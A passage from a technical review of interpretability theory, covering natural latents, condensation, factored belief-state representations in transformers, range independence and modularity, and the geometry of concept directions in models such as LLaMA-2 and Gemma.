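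The approximate version allows small errors. The mediation error ε_med measures how far the parts are from independence given Λ, and with two parts it equals the mutual information that they still share. The redundancy error ε_red is the largest uncertainty that any single part leaves about Λ′. The theorem then becomes

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely beforehand. Someone flips the coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly. The majority in the first batch is nearly redundant, since the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, almost all from coins that are close to fair. The theorem guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within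 about 0.12 bits. The bounds get worse as the number of parts grows, so treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 usually gives a better guarantee than treating them as 1,000 parts.

### Translation between two models

Wentworth and Lorell consider two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents. Each latent must mediate between X₁ and X₂. In the result that matters most for interpretability, they prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

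One direction follows from the theorem above, since Bob's latent is a mediator and Alice's is redundant. For the other direction, Bob can choose X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent. Alice's guarantee must hold for both choices, so X₁ alone and X₂ alone must each determine her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

If Alice is a human analyst and Bob a network, the theorem gives a reason to expect some human concepts inside the network, without assuming that the network was built to resemble a person. The guarantee is fairly weak, though. The concept can be any function of Bob's latent, however complicated, so a linear probe might not find it even if the network's internal variables determine it. The theorem also doesn't establish whether later layers use the concept.

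Natural latents do not always exist. With two parts, an exact one requires some function of X₁ that always equals some function of X₂, and the parts must be independent once that common value is known. In case 1 of the first section, tense (A) and sentiment (B) agree on 90% of inputs. All four combinations occur, so no function of A always equals a function of B unless both are constant. A constant doesn't mediate, because A and B are correlated, so there is no exact natural latent. An approximate candidate is a hidden yes/no cause from which A and B each differ on 5.3% of inputs. It mediates exactly, but either variable alone leaves 0.30 bits of uncertainty about it. The theorem therefore guarantees only that any other mediator leaves at most 0.60 bits of uncertainty about this cause, whose total entropy is 1 bit.

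The answer changes if the analyst instead divides the same data into A + B and A − B, which amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees. You can now tell from either part whether tense and sentiment differ, because they differ exactly when A + B is 1, which is also when A − B is not 0. If they agree, A − B is always 0, and if they differ, A + B is always 1, so the parts share no other information. "Tense and sentiment differ" is therefore an exact natural latent of the rotated parts, although few people would call it a concept.

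Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that Alice and Bob have to agree on how to divide the observations, and they usually have in mind parts separated in space or time. Text can be divided this way, so an analyst can compare activations at two distant positions and look for what they share. A single activation vector has no such division, so the choice of axes can determine what the analyst finds. Their paper does not test a trained network.

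### Condensation

A single shared variable is seldom enough to describe data with many parts, because some information belongs to all the parts, some to a few and some to only one. Sam Eisenstat, who co-wrote *Factored Space Models*, developed a theory for this in 2025 called *condensation*. Demski (2025) explains it in *Condensation* using the example of an information desk. Each notebook at the desk has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A guest may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to organize the notebooks so that the clerk fetches as little text as possible. For example, fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so it helps to put those in a separate notebook with both tags.

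In the probabilistic version, the answers are the given variables and the notebooks are latents. The cost of a set of questions Q is

score(Q) = Σ H(Λ | latents with all of Λ's tags and more),

where the sum runs over the latents with at least one tag in Q. The score can never fall below the joint entropy of the answers. If it equals the joint entropy for every Q, the condensation is *perfect*.

In *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) illustrate the score with 36 points in a plane. The points form four clusters, which are paired into two groups. A model that generates all the points from one block of random numbers scores well only on the full set. A model with separate latents for the group centres, the cluster centres and the clusters' common shape scores well on most subsets. Its score isn't perfect because a single point gives only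 a rough estimate of its cluster's centre.

A condensation is perfect only if, among other things, each latent is a function of any single variable it helps to explain. This is the redundancy condition again. Under that condition, two perfect condensations of the same data must agree, in the sense that each latent in one, together with all the latents above it, determines its counterpart in the other. Gillen and Chiang show that a natural latent is the special case with one shared latent and a private latent for each part.

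No perfect condensation exists for the xor example, which consists of two independent fair bits, U₁ and U₂, and their xor. Any one of these variables contains 1 bit, any two contain 2 bits, and all three together also contain 2. Since the third variable adds nothing to the other two, any notebook with a single tag must be empty. The clerk may fetch only 1 of the 2 bits to answer a question about one variable, so the other bit must be in the notebook tagged with just the other two variables. The same holds for each of the three pairs, so the notebooks would have to hold 3 bits in total, but the data contain only 2. Demski traces such failures to this kind of interaction among three variables and notes that in some cases not even an approximately perfect condensation exists. He also notes that the theory counts only what the clerk has to fetch and ignores the computation needed to use it.

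Eisenstat (2026) notes in *Research directions in condensation* that there are few examples. In one that works, a bag holds dice with different unknown biases, and each observation is the sum of two rolls. Every die contributes to many observations, and the theory recovers the biases as latents. He would like less artificial examples, but a picture of a tree shows why they are hard to find. The latent for the tree's overall shape has to be recoverable without the latent for a branch, yet nobody can judge the overall shape well without looking at the area around that branch. The present theorems work best when the scales are far apart. For a random walk, he expects each latent in one description to correspond to a few latents in another, rather than to exactly one.

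Demski suggested treating a network's activations as the given variables and condensing them into more interpretable features. The closest work to this is a blog post, *Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026), which tags features of a trained model based on their mutual information with words or word pieces. The tags therefore depend on the analyst's choice of text, as the separability index does.

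## Properties of the training data that lead networks to store variables apart

The training text affects a network's weights, which determine where each layer stores what it computes. The text an analyst chooses for studying the network can make two features look dependent or independent, but it doesn't change the network. Two theories predict from the training data whether a network will store two variables apart. One is based on what a reader still doesn't know after seeing part of a sequence, and the other is based on which combinations of values ever occur.

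### Beliefs about hidden states

Language models read and predict text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) treats the tokens as the output of a process with hidden states. In the simplest version, a *hidden Markov model*, the process emits a token and moves to a new state at each step, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Predicting the next token as well as possible requires the probability of each hidden state, given the tokens so far. The list of these probabilities is the *predictive vector*, η. Two texts with the same predictive vector have the same distribution of continuations.

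For each token x, let the matrix T(x) hold the probabilities of emitting x and moving from one state (the row) to another (the column). Seeing x changes the predictive vector to

η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) 1),

where 1 is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of x, and dividing by it makes the new entries add up to one.

Shai and colleagues work through a process with two states. In state 1, it always emits a 1, then moves to state 2 with probability p. In state 2, it either emits a 0 and returns to state 1, with probability q, or emits a 1 and stays. If p and q are both one half, the two states are equally likely at the start. After a 0, the process must be in state 1, so the predictive vector becomes (1, 0). If the first symbol is a 1, the vector becomes (1/3, 2/3).

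If two independent copies run together, a single token can stand for each pair of outputs. After the token for outputs (1, 0), the state probabilities are (1/3, 2/3) for the first copy and (1, 0) for the second. The probability of each joint state is the product of the separate probabilities, so both copies are in state 1 with probability 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. A predictive vector that factors this way is called a *product state*.

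Beliefs remain product states if every token's matrix has the form

T(x) = T₁(x) ⊗ T₂(x) ⊗ … ⊗ T_N(x),

with one matrix for each of the N factors. The tensor product ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. It has the property that

(η₁ ⊗ η₂)(T₁ ⊗ T₂) = (η₁T₁) ⊗ (η₂T₂),

so updating the joint beliefs amounts to updating the beliefs about each factor alone. The starting beliefs must also be a product state, although slightly correlated ones generally approach a product state as more tokens arrive.

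Shai and colleagues call such factors *conditionally independent*. The factors can still influence each other. For example, the second copy's probabilities may depend on the first copy's latest output, because the token reveals that output. The factors' states may then be correlated across the data, as long as they are independent given the tokens so far. In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, the tokens mediate between the states.

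A token that shows only a combination of outputs violates the condition. If one token stood for both (0, 0) and (1, 1), it would show that the outputs matched but not what they were, as with the two matching coins in the previous section. The token's matrix would be a sum of two tensor products, which is generally not a tensor product itself.

### Joint and factored representations

A network could store these beliefs in two ways. A *joint representation* contains the probability of every combination of hidden states. If factor n has dₙ states, this takes

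d₁ · d₂ · … · d_N − 1

dimensions, one fewer than the number of combinations because the probabilities add up to one. A *factored representation* keeps the beliefs about each factor in a separate subspace, orthogonal to the others, which takes only

(d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1)

dimensions.

The beliefs about one factor can be computed by summing the joint probabilities over the states of all the other factors, so a linear map takes the joint representation to the factored one. The map loses no information for product states, where the factors are independent, because multiplying the separate beliefs recovers the joint ones. If the beliefs are correlated, the factored representation doesn't preserve the correlation, and many joint states map to the same factored representation.

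Since the map is linear, a linear probe can read the beliefs about one factor from either representation. We can therefore tell which of the two a network uses from the number of dimensions, but not from a successful probe.

The mathematics shows when a factored representation is good enough, but not that training will produce it. Shai and colleagues' *factored world hypothesis* is that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have a built-in tendency towards factored representations, even when a joint representation would predict better.

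### Five factors in a small transformer

Small transformers were trained on sequences generated from five factors, each with a three-dimensional latent space. Three are hidden Markov models with three possible outputs each. The other two have four possible outputs each and follow a process that no finite hidden Markov model can reproduce. Each of the 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations of outputs has its own token, and a start-of-sequence token brings the vocabulary to 433. A token's label doesn't indicate which outputs it combines. The joint representation varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, and the factored one varies in 5 × 2 = 10.

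For a network trained on independent factors, the researchers counted how many orthogonal directions they needed to account for 95% of the variance in the activations. An ideal factored representation needs 10, and an ideal joint representation needs 135. The network started at about 100, dropped below 10 early in training, and settled at 11. Its activation vectors had only 120 entries, too few for the full joint representation, so the better evidence comes from networks with 480 entries, which were large enough for the joint representation but still learned a factored one.

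To find each factor's subspace, they varied that factor's outputs while holding the other four fixed. They measured the overlap between two subspaces as the average squared cosine of the angles between them, which is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. For all ten pairs of factors, the overlap between the subspaces spanned by each factor's two main directions fell markedly during training.

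They also compared the sum of the factors' separate dimensions, 14, with the number the factors occupied together, 12, and took the small gap as a sign of near-orthogonality. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because dimensions add up whenever subspaces have no direction in common, even if the subspaces are not at right angles. In case 2 of the first section, u and v occupy one dimension each and two together, but the angle between them is 60 degrees and their overlap is 0.25.

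The separation begins before the first layer, in the table that assigns a vector to each token. After training, this table had about 12 significant dimensions, which matches the total if each factor with three outputs uses two dimensions and each factor with four outputs uses three.

In a second experiment, the factors formed a chain in which each factor's behaviour depended on what the previous factor had just emitted. The tensor-product condition still holds in this case, and the activations again contracted to 10 dimensions. The network therefore stored the factors separately even though they were correlated in the data.

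### When the factors do not separate

A third experiment broke the condition by replacing some tokens with random ones. In the two-copy example, suppose that a noisy channel replaces one token in five with a random choice from the four, and that the first token to arrive is the one for (0, 0). If the token is genuine, both copies are in state 1, and if it is noise, it carries no information about either. The updated probability that both are in state 1 is 0.625. Each copy is in state 1 with probability 0.75, so if the copies were independent, the probability that both are in state 1 would be 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. The copies now have 0.07 bits of mutual information, which a factored representation cannot store.

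Shai and colleagues tested noise levels from 0 to 50%. At every level, the network contracted to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps and expanded only later. With up to 5% noise, the final result was close to the noise-free one. At 10% and above, the network finished with more dimensions, though even at high noise its activations resembled the factored prediction more than the joint one.

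They conclude that the network has a preference for the factored form, even where it reduces accuracy, because a network that simply found the lowest loss would not learn that form first. However, gradient descent doesn't go straight to the lowest loss. It tends to learn first whatever reduces the loss fastest, and beliefs about single factors probably help more than the correlations between them. The experiment does show that factored representations appear early and last a long time under mild noise, even if "preference" is too strong a word.

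The output layer may also favour factoring. With independent factors, the probability of a token is the product of five output probabilities, one per factor, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. A transformer's last step exponentiates its scores, which turns sums into products, so the network can simply add a separate contribution from each factor. Shai and colleagues point out that each factor's predictive vector in their data corresponds one-to-one to the probabilities of its next output. The network could therefore be storing these probabilities rather than beliefs about hidden states.

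Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, showed a weaker version of the effect. A simple one with 32 entries used about 10 dimensions, and one with 64 entries used about 16.

### The cost of mixing two variables in one neuron

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, start from a question in neuroscience, where some neurons respond to a single variable and others to several. Their network receives a list of variables s, called sources, and has to reproduce them exactly from its neurons' activities z. It minimises

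⟨‖z‖²⟩ + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²)

subject to

z = W_in s + b_in, s = W_out z + b_out, z ≥ 0,

where ⟨ ⟩ is an average over the data. The network thus has to use as little activity and as small weights as possible, and no activity may be negative. The solution is *modular* if each neuron depends on at most one source. This is stricter than storing the sources in orthogonal subspaces.

The penalty on the weights favours orthogonal directions but doesn't favour any particular set of neurons. The requirement that activity be nonnegative determines whether neurons are pure or mixed. A neuron needs a constant offset large enough to keep its lowest value at zero, and this offset uses energy.

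In a pure code for the two on/off variables A and B, one neuron equals A and another equals B. A neuron that mixes them equally computes A + B, A − B + 1, B − A + 1 or 2 − A − B, where the constant is the smallest that avoids negative values. If all four combinations of A and B are equally common, the two pure neurons have a total average squared activity of 1, while each mixed neuron has 1.5, so splitting a mixed neuron into two pure ones saves energy.

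If A and B are never on together, 2 − A − B never falls below 1, so the offset can shrink by 1. The neuron becomes 1 − A − B, which is active only when both variables are off. If the other three combinations are equally common, its average squared activity is 1/3, compared with 2/3 for the two pure neurons combined, so mixing now saves energy.

| Data | Information shared by A and B (bits) | Energy of two pure neurons | Energy of cheapest equal mixture |
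|---|---|---|---|
| All four combinations equally common | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| A equals B on 90% of inputs (case 1) | 0.53 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Both on for 1% of inputs, other combinations 33% each | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Never both on, other combinations equally common | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The network should store the variables in case 1 in separate neurons and mix those in the last row, even though the variables in case 1 share twice as much information with each other.

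### Range independence

The general theorem covers mixtures in any proportion. Let s̄ⱼ be source j minus its average, with its sign chosen so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. The best representation is modular if and only if

(min w · s̄)² + Σ wⱼwₖ⟨s̄ⱼs̄ₖ⟩ > Σ (wⱼ min s̄ⱼ)²

for every list of weights w with at least two nonzero entries. The minimum runs over the data, and the first sum runs over all pairs of different sources. The first term is the squared offset of a mixed neuron with weights w, and the right-hand side adds up the squared offsets of the pure neurons that could replace it. The middle term accounts for correlation. The penalty strength λ does not appear.

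The theorem implies a simpler condition. Sources are *range independent* if every extreme value of one occurs together with every extreme value of each of the others. For two sources, this means the data reach all four corners of a rectangle. When sources are range independent, the best representation is modular, however strongly they are correlated.

Data that reach every corner are sufficient for separate storage, but not necessary. For two uncorrelated sources spread symmetrically over a square, the theorem requires only that the data surround the circle touching the square's four sides. If all four corners are trimmed equally, mixing the sources becomes worthwhile only once the cuts go past a regular octagon.

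Rare corners matter because exact reproduction is required. Dorrell and colleagues tested data like those in the third row of the table, with one corner at 1% and the others at 33%. The network was modular when errors were penalized heavily, but with a lighter penalty it mixed the variables and made errors on the rare corner.

### Tests of range independence

Dorrell and colleagues also trained nonlinear networks. In one task, the network had to output which of nine blocks in a 9 by 9 image contained the single lit pixel, and where in that block the pixel was. With non-negative activities and energy penalties, the hidden layer used separate neurons for the block and the position within it. Without these constraints, its neurons responded to both.

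Removing combinations from one corner of the training data caused severe mixing. Removing combinations along the diagonal, or duplicating some to create a correlation, had much less effect for the same amount of shared information. Removing just one corner combination did not cause mixing, which fits the full theorem because the rest of the grid still surrounds the circle. A network trained to reproduce 12,288 images showed the same overall pattern.

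Recurrent networks that produced two waves represented them separately unless one frequency was a whole-number multiple of the other. In that case, some combinations of high and low values never occur, so the networks mixed the two representations. In another task, a recurrent network tracked its position and its distance from a reward. It stored the two in separate neurons as long as some training rooms had randomly placed rewards, rather than every room having them in the same fixed locations.

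An observer who doesn't know every source a network encodes can mislabel its neurons. In one experiment, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated but range independent, and each neuron encoded one object. An observer who knew about only two of the objects would have concluded that the neurons for the third responded to a mixture of those two. Dorrell and colleagues avoid this error by measuring the information a neuron carries about one source when all the others are known, but that requires a complete list of sources.

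### Where the two theories differ

Neither data condition implies the other. If the second factor in a chain must emit a 0 whenever the first emits a 1, the output pair (1, 1) never occurs, but the tensor-product condition still holds, so a factored representation loses no information. In the noisy example, every combination of hidden states occurs, but the reader's beliefs about the two copies are correlated.

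The theories also concern different kinds of variables. Dorrell and colleagues' network only has to reproduce sources that have definite values, while Shai and colleagues' network has to represent uncertainty, including any correlation in it. So range independence doesn't guarantee that separate beliefs are enough for prediction.

The assumptions about the network also differ. Dorrell and colleagues prove which solution is optimal, but only for a linear network with non-negative activities and penalties on energy. Shai and colleagues use ordinary transformers without such penalties, but their claim about what training produces is based on experiments with small networks. They predict separate subspaces rather than separate neurons, so their theory could hold in a layer where every neuron responds to several variables.

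### Evidence from language models

Shai and colleagues think it plausible that their hypothesis extends to large models, which must fit a lot into each layer. The arithmetic supports this, because a joint representation of just twelve two-state variables would take 4,095 dimensions, nearly all the dimensions available in a model whose activation vectors have 4,096 entries. But this only rules out a complete joint representation, and a network could still store some correlations and ignore others.

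Natural text also violates the tensor-product condition to some extent. In the synthetic data, each noise-free token reveals the output of every factor, but a word like "bank" doesn't reveal whether the topic is finance or rivers. After an ambiguous word, beliefs about the topic may be correlated with beliefs about something else. The noise experiments suggest that a network can still store factors separately when the violations are small, but it is unclear how large they are in ordinary text.

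Range independence may be common in a large text collection, because most pairs of everyday concepts occur in every combination. Many of those combinations are rare, though, and may not affect a network that is allowed some error. The theory also doesn't apply directly to the activation vectors passed between a transformer's layers, because their entries can be negative.

Feucht and colleagues found period-2 and period-10 features in Llama 3.1 8B that the model computes separately, contrary to what the theory would suggest. Five cycles of the shorter wave fit exactly into one of the longer, the kind of ratio that led Dorrell and colleagues' networks to mix variables. Llama's neurons can take negative values, so the result doesn't refute the theorem, but it suggests that missing combinations predict mixing poorly in such models.

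Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states more directly in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes at the best layers accounted for 83% to 99% of the variance in the correct beliefs. Targeted changes to the belief subspace left the predictions about as good as before, but substituting an unrelated belief made them much worse. These results are good evidence that models trained on ordinary text can form the beliefs that Shai and colleagues' theory requires. They don't test factoring, because each sequence came from a single process.

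*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for similar beliefs about natural text. The method groups SAE directions into clusters and looks for triangles and tetrahedra, the shapes formed by probabilities over three and four states. On synthetic data with five factors and 432 tokens, it recovered all five factors. In Gemma, 13 clusters had a suitable shape. But several SAE directions can cover different parts of a triangle without representing a mixture of states, so Levinson checked whether position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single direction did.

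Five of the 13 clusters passed on at least one of two sets of inputs, while none of three clusters of randomly grouped directions did. This is weak evidence, because if the five passes had been distributed at random among all 16 clusters, the three random ones would have received none 29% of the time. Steering scores for the random clusters also overlapped with those for most of the real ones. The best candidate seems to track grammatical person and did well in both tests, but Levinson describes the findings as preliminary.

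*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) proposes a test between these two that plants a known hidden variable in realistic text. Planting two variables would extend the test to factoring. A researcher could then vary the correlation between the variables, remove one combination of their values, or make some words ambiguous between them, and see which changes lead a model to store the variables together.

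## Orthogonal directions and the choice of inner product

Shai and colleagues took orthogonal subspaces as a sign that a network stores its factors separately. They measured the angles with the ordinary dot product in the network's own coordinates. Those coordinates are partly arbitrary at the output of a language model, so two models can make identical predictions even if two concepts are orthogonal in one model but not the other.

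### The same predictions from different angles

At its last layer, a language model has an activation vector λ(x) for the text x so far, and a fixed *output vector* γ(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. The probability of the next token is

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y)).

Suppose the vocabulary has four words and the vectors have two entries. Some text has the activation vector (2, 1) in version 1 of the model and (2, −1) in version 2.

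| Word | Output vector, version 1 | Output vector, version 2 | Score in both | Probability in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 3% |
| queen | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 24% |
| roi | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 9% |
| reine | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 3 | 64% |

Going from male to female adds (1, 0) to the output vector in both versions. Going from English to French adds (0, 1) in version 1 and (1, 1) in version 2, so the angle between the two directions is 90 degrees in version 1 and 45 degrees in version 2.

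Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give the general argument. For any invertible matrix A, we can replace every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and every λ(x) with A⁻ᵀλ(x), where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. The two changes cancel in the dot product, so every prediction stays the same. The training loss depends on these vectors only through the predictions, so it is the same for every choice of A.

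The predictions do determine the dot product between a change in the activation vector and a difference between output vectors. In version 1, adding (1, 0) to the activation vector favours the feminine words without affecting the choice of language. The equivalent change in version 2 is (1, −1), because adding (1, 0) there would also favour the French words. An analyst who steered version 2 along the difference between "queen" and "king" would therefore wrongly conclude that the model can't change gender without changing language.

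The argument is exact only at the last layer. In earlier layers of a transformer, normalization steps rescale each activation vector according to its Euclidean length. Rotations preserve that length, but most other linear changes of coordinates do not, so the choice of coordinates is less arbitrary in those layers.

### Concepts as pairs of words

Park and colleagues looked for a way to measure angles that reflects meaning. They define a concept through pairs of outputs that differ only in that concept. For example, the pairs (man, woman) and (king, queen) belong to the concept male⇒female. Two concepts are *causally separable* if every combination of their values is a possible output. Male⇒female and English⇒French are separable because king, queen, roi and reine cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable because a word can't be changed into French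 and Russian at once.

A concept has a linear representation if the differences between the output vectors in all its pairs point in the same direction. This direction, γ_W, then works as a probe. If a text must continue with either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are proportional to λ(x) · γ_W. A probe fitted to ordinary text could also pick up correlated concepts. If French text were mostly about men, a probe for French might partly detect male subjects, but a direction taken from word pairs would not.

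An *inner product* generalizes the dot product to

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv,

where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length. The ordinary dot product has M equal to the identity matrix. Park and colleagues call an inner product *causal* if ⟨γ_W, γ_Z⟩ = 0 for every pair of causally separable concepts W and Z. If there are enough separable concepts to span the space, Mγ_W is also the change to the activation vector that affects W and leaves the concepts separable from it alone.

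### Estimating the inner product from the vocabulary

Finding M directly would require the directions of thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues use an assumption about words instead. If someone draws a token at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They stress that this concerns the list of tokens, where each counts once, rather than text, where the two could well be correlated. The assumption leads to the estimate

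⟨u, v⟩_C = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. Using this formula is the same as first *whitening* the output vectors, which means stretching and rotating them until they vary equally in every direction, and then taking ordinary dot products. In the four-word example it gives 90 degrees in both versions, because any matrix A cancels out.

Requiring separable concepts to be orthogonal doesn't determine a unique causal inner product. In d dimensions, it leaves d parameters free. Park and colleagues have no principle for setting these parameters and take the simplest option. Other options would keep the same d mutually separable concepts orthogonal but could change the angles between other directions.

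The estimate also depends on which words are single tokens. If "reine" were split into two tokens and dropped from the example, the estimated angle would fall from 90 to 60 degrees, even though no other vector had moved. A single word has that much influence only in a tiny vocabulary, but LLaMA-2 does split some words this way ("princess" becomes "prin" and "cess"), and losing more words from one language or gender than another could distort the estimate.

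If each token is scored along the steering directions for W and Z, the estimated inner product ⟨γ_W, γ_Z⟩_C is exactly the covariance of the two scores over the vocabulary. So γ_W and γ_Z are orthogonal under this inner product when the scores are uncorrelated. Park and colleagues check separately that the scores are uncorrelated for separable concepts, but this mostly repeats the orthogonality result.

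### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and representations with 4,096 dimensions. They used 22 concepts, such as verb endings and plurals, from a standard set of word analogies, along with four pairs of languages and one contrast between common and uncommon synonyms. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs.

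To test whether each concept had a direction, they left out one word pair at a time, averaged the differences between the words in the other pairs, and measured how closely the omitted pair's difference aligned with that average. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the omitted pairs aligned with the average much better than random pairs of words did. The exception was thing⇒part, as in "bus" and "seats".

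Most concepts were nearly orthogonal under the estimated inner product, but ten verb concepts overlapped one another, and so did the language pairs. Capitalization overlapped with every language pair except French⇒Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar capitalization rules while English and German differ.

The ordinary dot product also made most separable concepts orthogonal in LLaMA-2, though less consistently than the estimated inner product. It gave common⇒uncommon a large overlap with many unrelated concepts, and it did not show the overlap between English⇒French and French⇒German, which both involve French. In Gemma-2B, a smaller model from Google, the ordinary dot product did not reflect meaning, but the estimated inner product did.

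### Right angles from training

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why the ordinary dot product works as well as it does in LLaMA-2. In its simplified account of language, each token stands for one combination of yes/no concepts. A text determines some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is about royalty but not whether it is male or female. A graph links concepts that depend directly on each other, and two concepts count as unrelated if no path connects them.

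Suppose that gender and language are unrelated and that the network has learned the correct probabilities. Finding out the language then does not change the log-odds of male against female. These log-odds are the dot product of the activation vector with the output difference for gender, so the change in the activation vector caused by finding out the language must be orthogonal to that output difference. If this change also points in the same direction as the output difference for language, the two output differences are orthogonal under the ordinary dot product.

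Whether the last condition holds depends on training. Jiang and colleagues prove that gradient descent aligns the two kinds of vector in a simplified part of the training problem if the vectors start out orthogonal and equally long. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between the two kinds was 0.97 to 0.99. Alignment was weaker in LLaMA-2, but still stronger for matching concepts than for others.

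The simulated networks also learned nearly orthogonal directions for concepts that depended on each other, so near-orthogonality does not require independence in the data. The dependence was mild, because each concept had a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 whatever the values of its causes, and no two concepts shared more than 0.12 bits of information. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the cosines are small because ruling out impossible tokens requires very long vectors, while the dot products between different concepts stay moderate.

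### Animals, mammals and birds

Many concepts don't come in pairs of words. For example, no word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each attribute a vector ℓ with a definite length in the whitened space. Ideally, every word with the attribute has the same projection onto ℓ, and every other word has a projection of zero. "Cat" and "dog" would then have the same projection onto the vector for "animal".

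One attribute is *subordinate* to another if every word that has the first also has the second, as with mammal and animal. Making the output more likely to be an animal should not change the odds of a mammal against a bird, since otherwise the vector would represent more than "animal". This leads to *hierarchical orthogonality*:

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0,

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal) = 0.

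The vectors (1, 0) for animal, (1, 1) for mammal and (1, −1) for bird satisfy both equations. The animal and mammal vectors are 45 degrees apart, but the mammal vector minus the animal vector, (0, 1), is orthogonal to the animal vector.

The researchers took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They estimated each noun category's vector in Gemma-2B from some of the category's words and tested it on the rest. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of a category and 0 for other words. The held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out members no longer scored near 1, so this result depends on meaning. Results for the verbs and for LLaMA-3 8B were largely similar.

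Jiang, Aragam and Veitch (2023), in *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality*, tried a geometric counterpart of conditional independence, in which two vectors become orthogonal once the direction of a third is removed from both. In word vectors from CLIP, a model that links images and text, removing the vector for a category's name reduced the similarity between words in that category more than between words from different categories.

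### Right angles from whitening

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a 2025 blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that these orthogonality results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". An earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, ran the hierarchy study's published code on two new sets of categories. In the first set, which covered emotions, joy and sadness came out orthogonal rather than opposite. The second set, five categories of unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", produced the same right angles. The later post found these right angles even with random, untrained output vectors.

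Part of the reason is that the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.016 in LLaMA-2 and 0.022 in Gemma-2B. Whitening adds to the effect. If king, queen, roi and reine are any four points in three dimensions that don't lie in one plane, whitening turns them into the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Opposite edges of a regular tetrahedron are perpendicular, so the step from king to queen becomes orthogonal to the step from roi to reine, although both represent the same concept.

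Real vocabularies have many more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the output vectors exactly orthogonal. But it still brings the typical dot product between two different tokens' vectors below 1/√d of their average squared length, whether or not the vectors were trained. The many near-zero values in the LLaMA-2 test are therefore weak evidence that the model separates those concepts. The agreement between different word pairs for the same concept and the blocks of related concepts are better evidence, because whitening doesn't produce either by default.

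Hierarchical orthogonality has a further problem, because the child's words are also the parent's words. Suppose that whitening has made three words orthogonal, with vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and that a category's vector is the average of its words' vectors. A parent category with all three words has the vector (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and a child with only the first has (1, 0, 0). The parent's dot product with the child is 1/3, and so is its dot product with itself, so the parent is orthogonal to the child minus the parent. The same calculation gives orthogonality for any subset of any category, however arbitrary.

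One of the researchers behind the hierarchy study replied under the earlier post, agreeing that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and describing new ones. Shuffling the output vectors among the words preserved the right angles as long as parent and child shared words, as the calculation predicts. The researchers then split the words used for the estimates so that parent and child no longer shared any. After that, the right angles disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones.

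This second control is convincing because unrelated parent and child categories with no words in common have nearly orthogonal vectors, so the parent is no longer orthogonal to the child minus the parent. By the same calculation, the cosine would be about −0.58 for a child with half as many words as its parent. The cosine returns to zero only if the child's words share a component with the other words in the parent category, which a representation of "animal" should provide.

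The exchange did not settle the case of joy and sadness. The reply from the hierarchy study was that some texts make words for both more likely, so the two directions need not be opposite. That seems right for a text such as "She was overcome with". The critics accepted that the new controls were much better but were still concerned about what the geometry means for steering.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses an even stricter control, which shuffles which vector belongs to which position within each small tree of 15 categories. The vectors and all the similarities between them stay the same, so only their match with the hierarchy can change.

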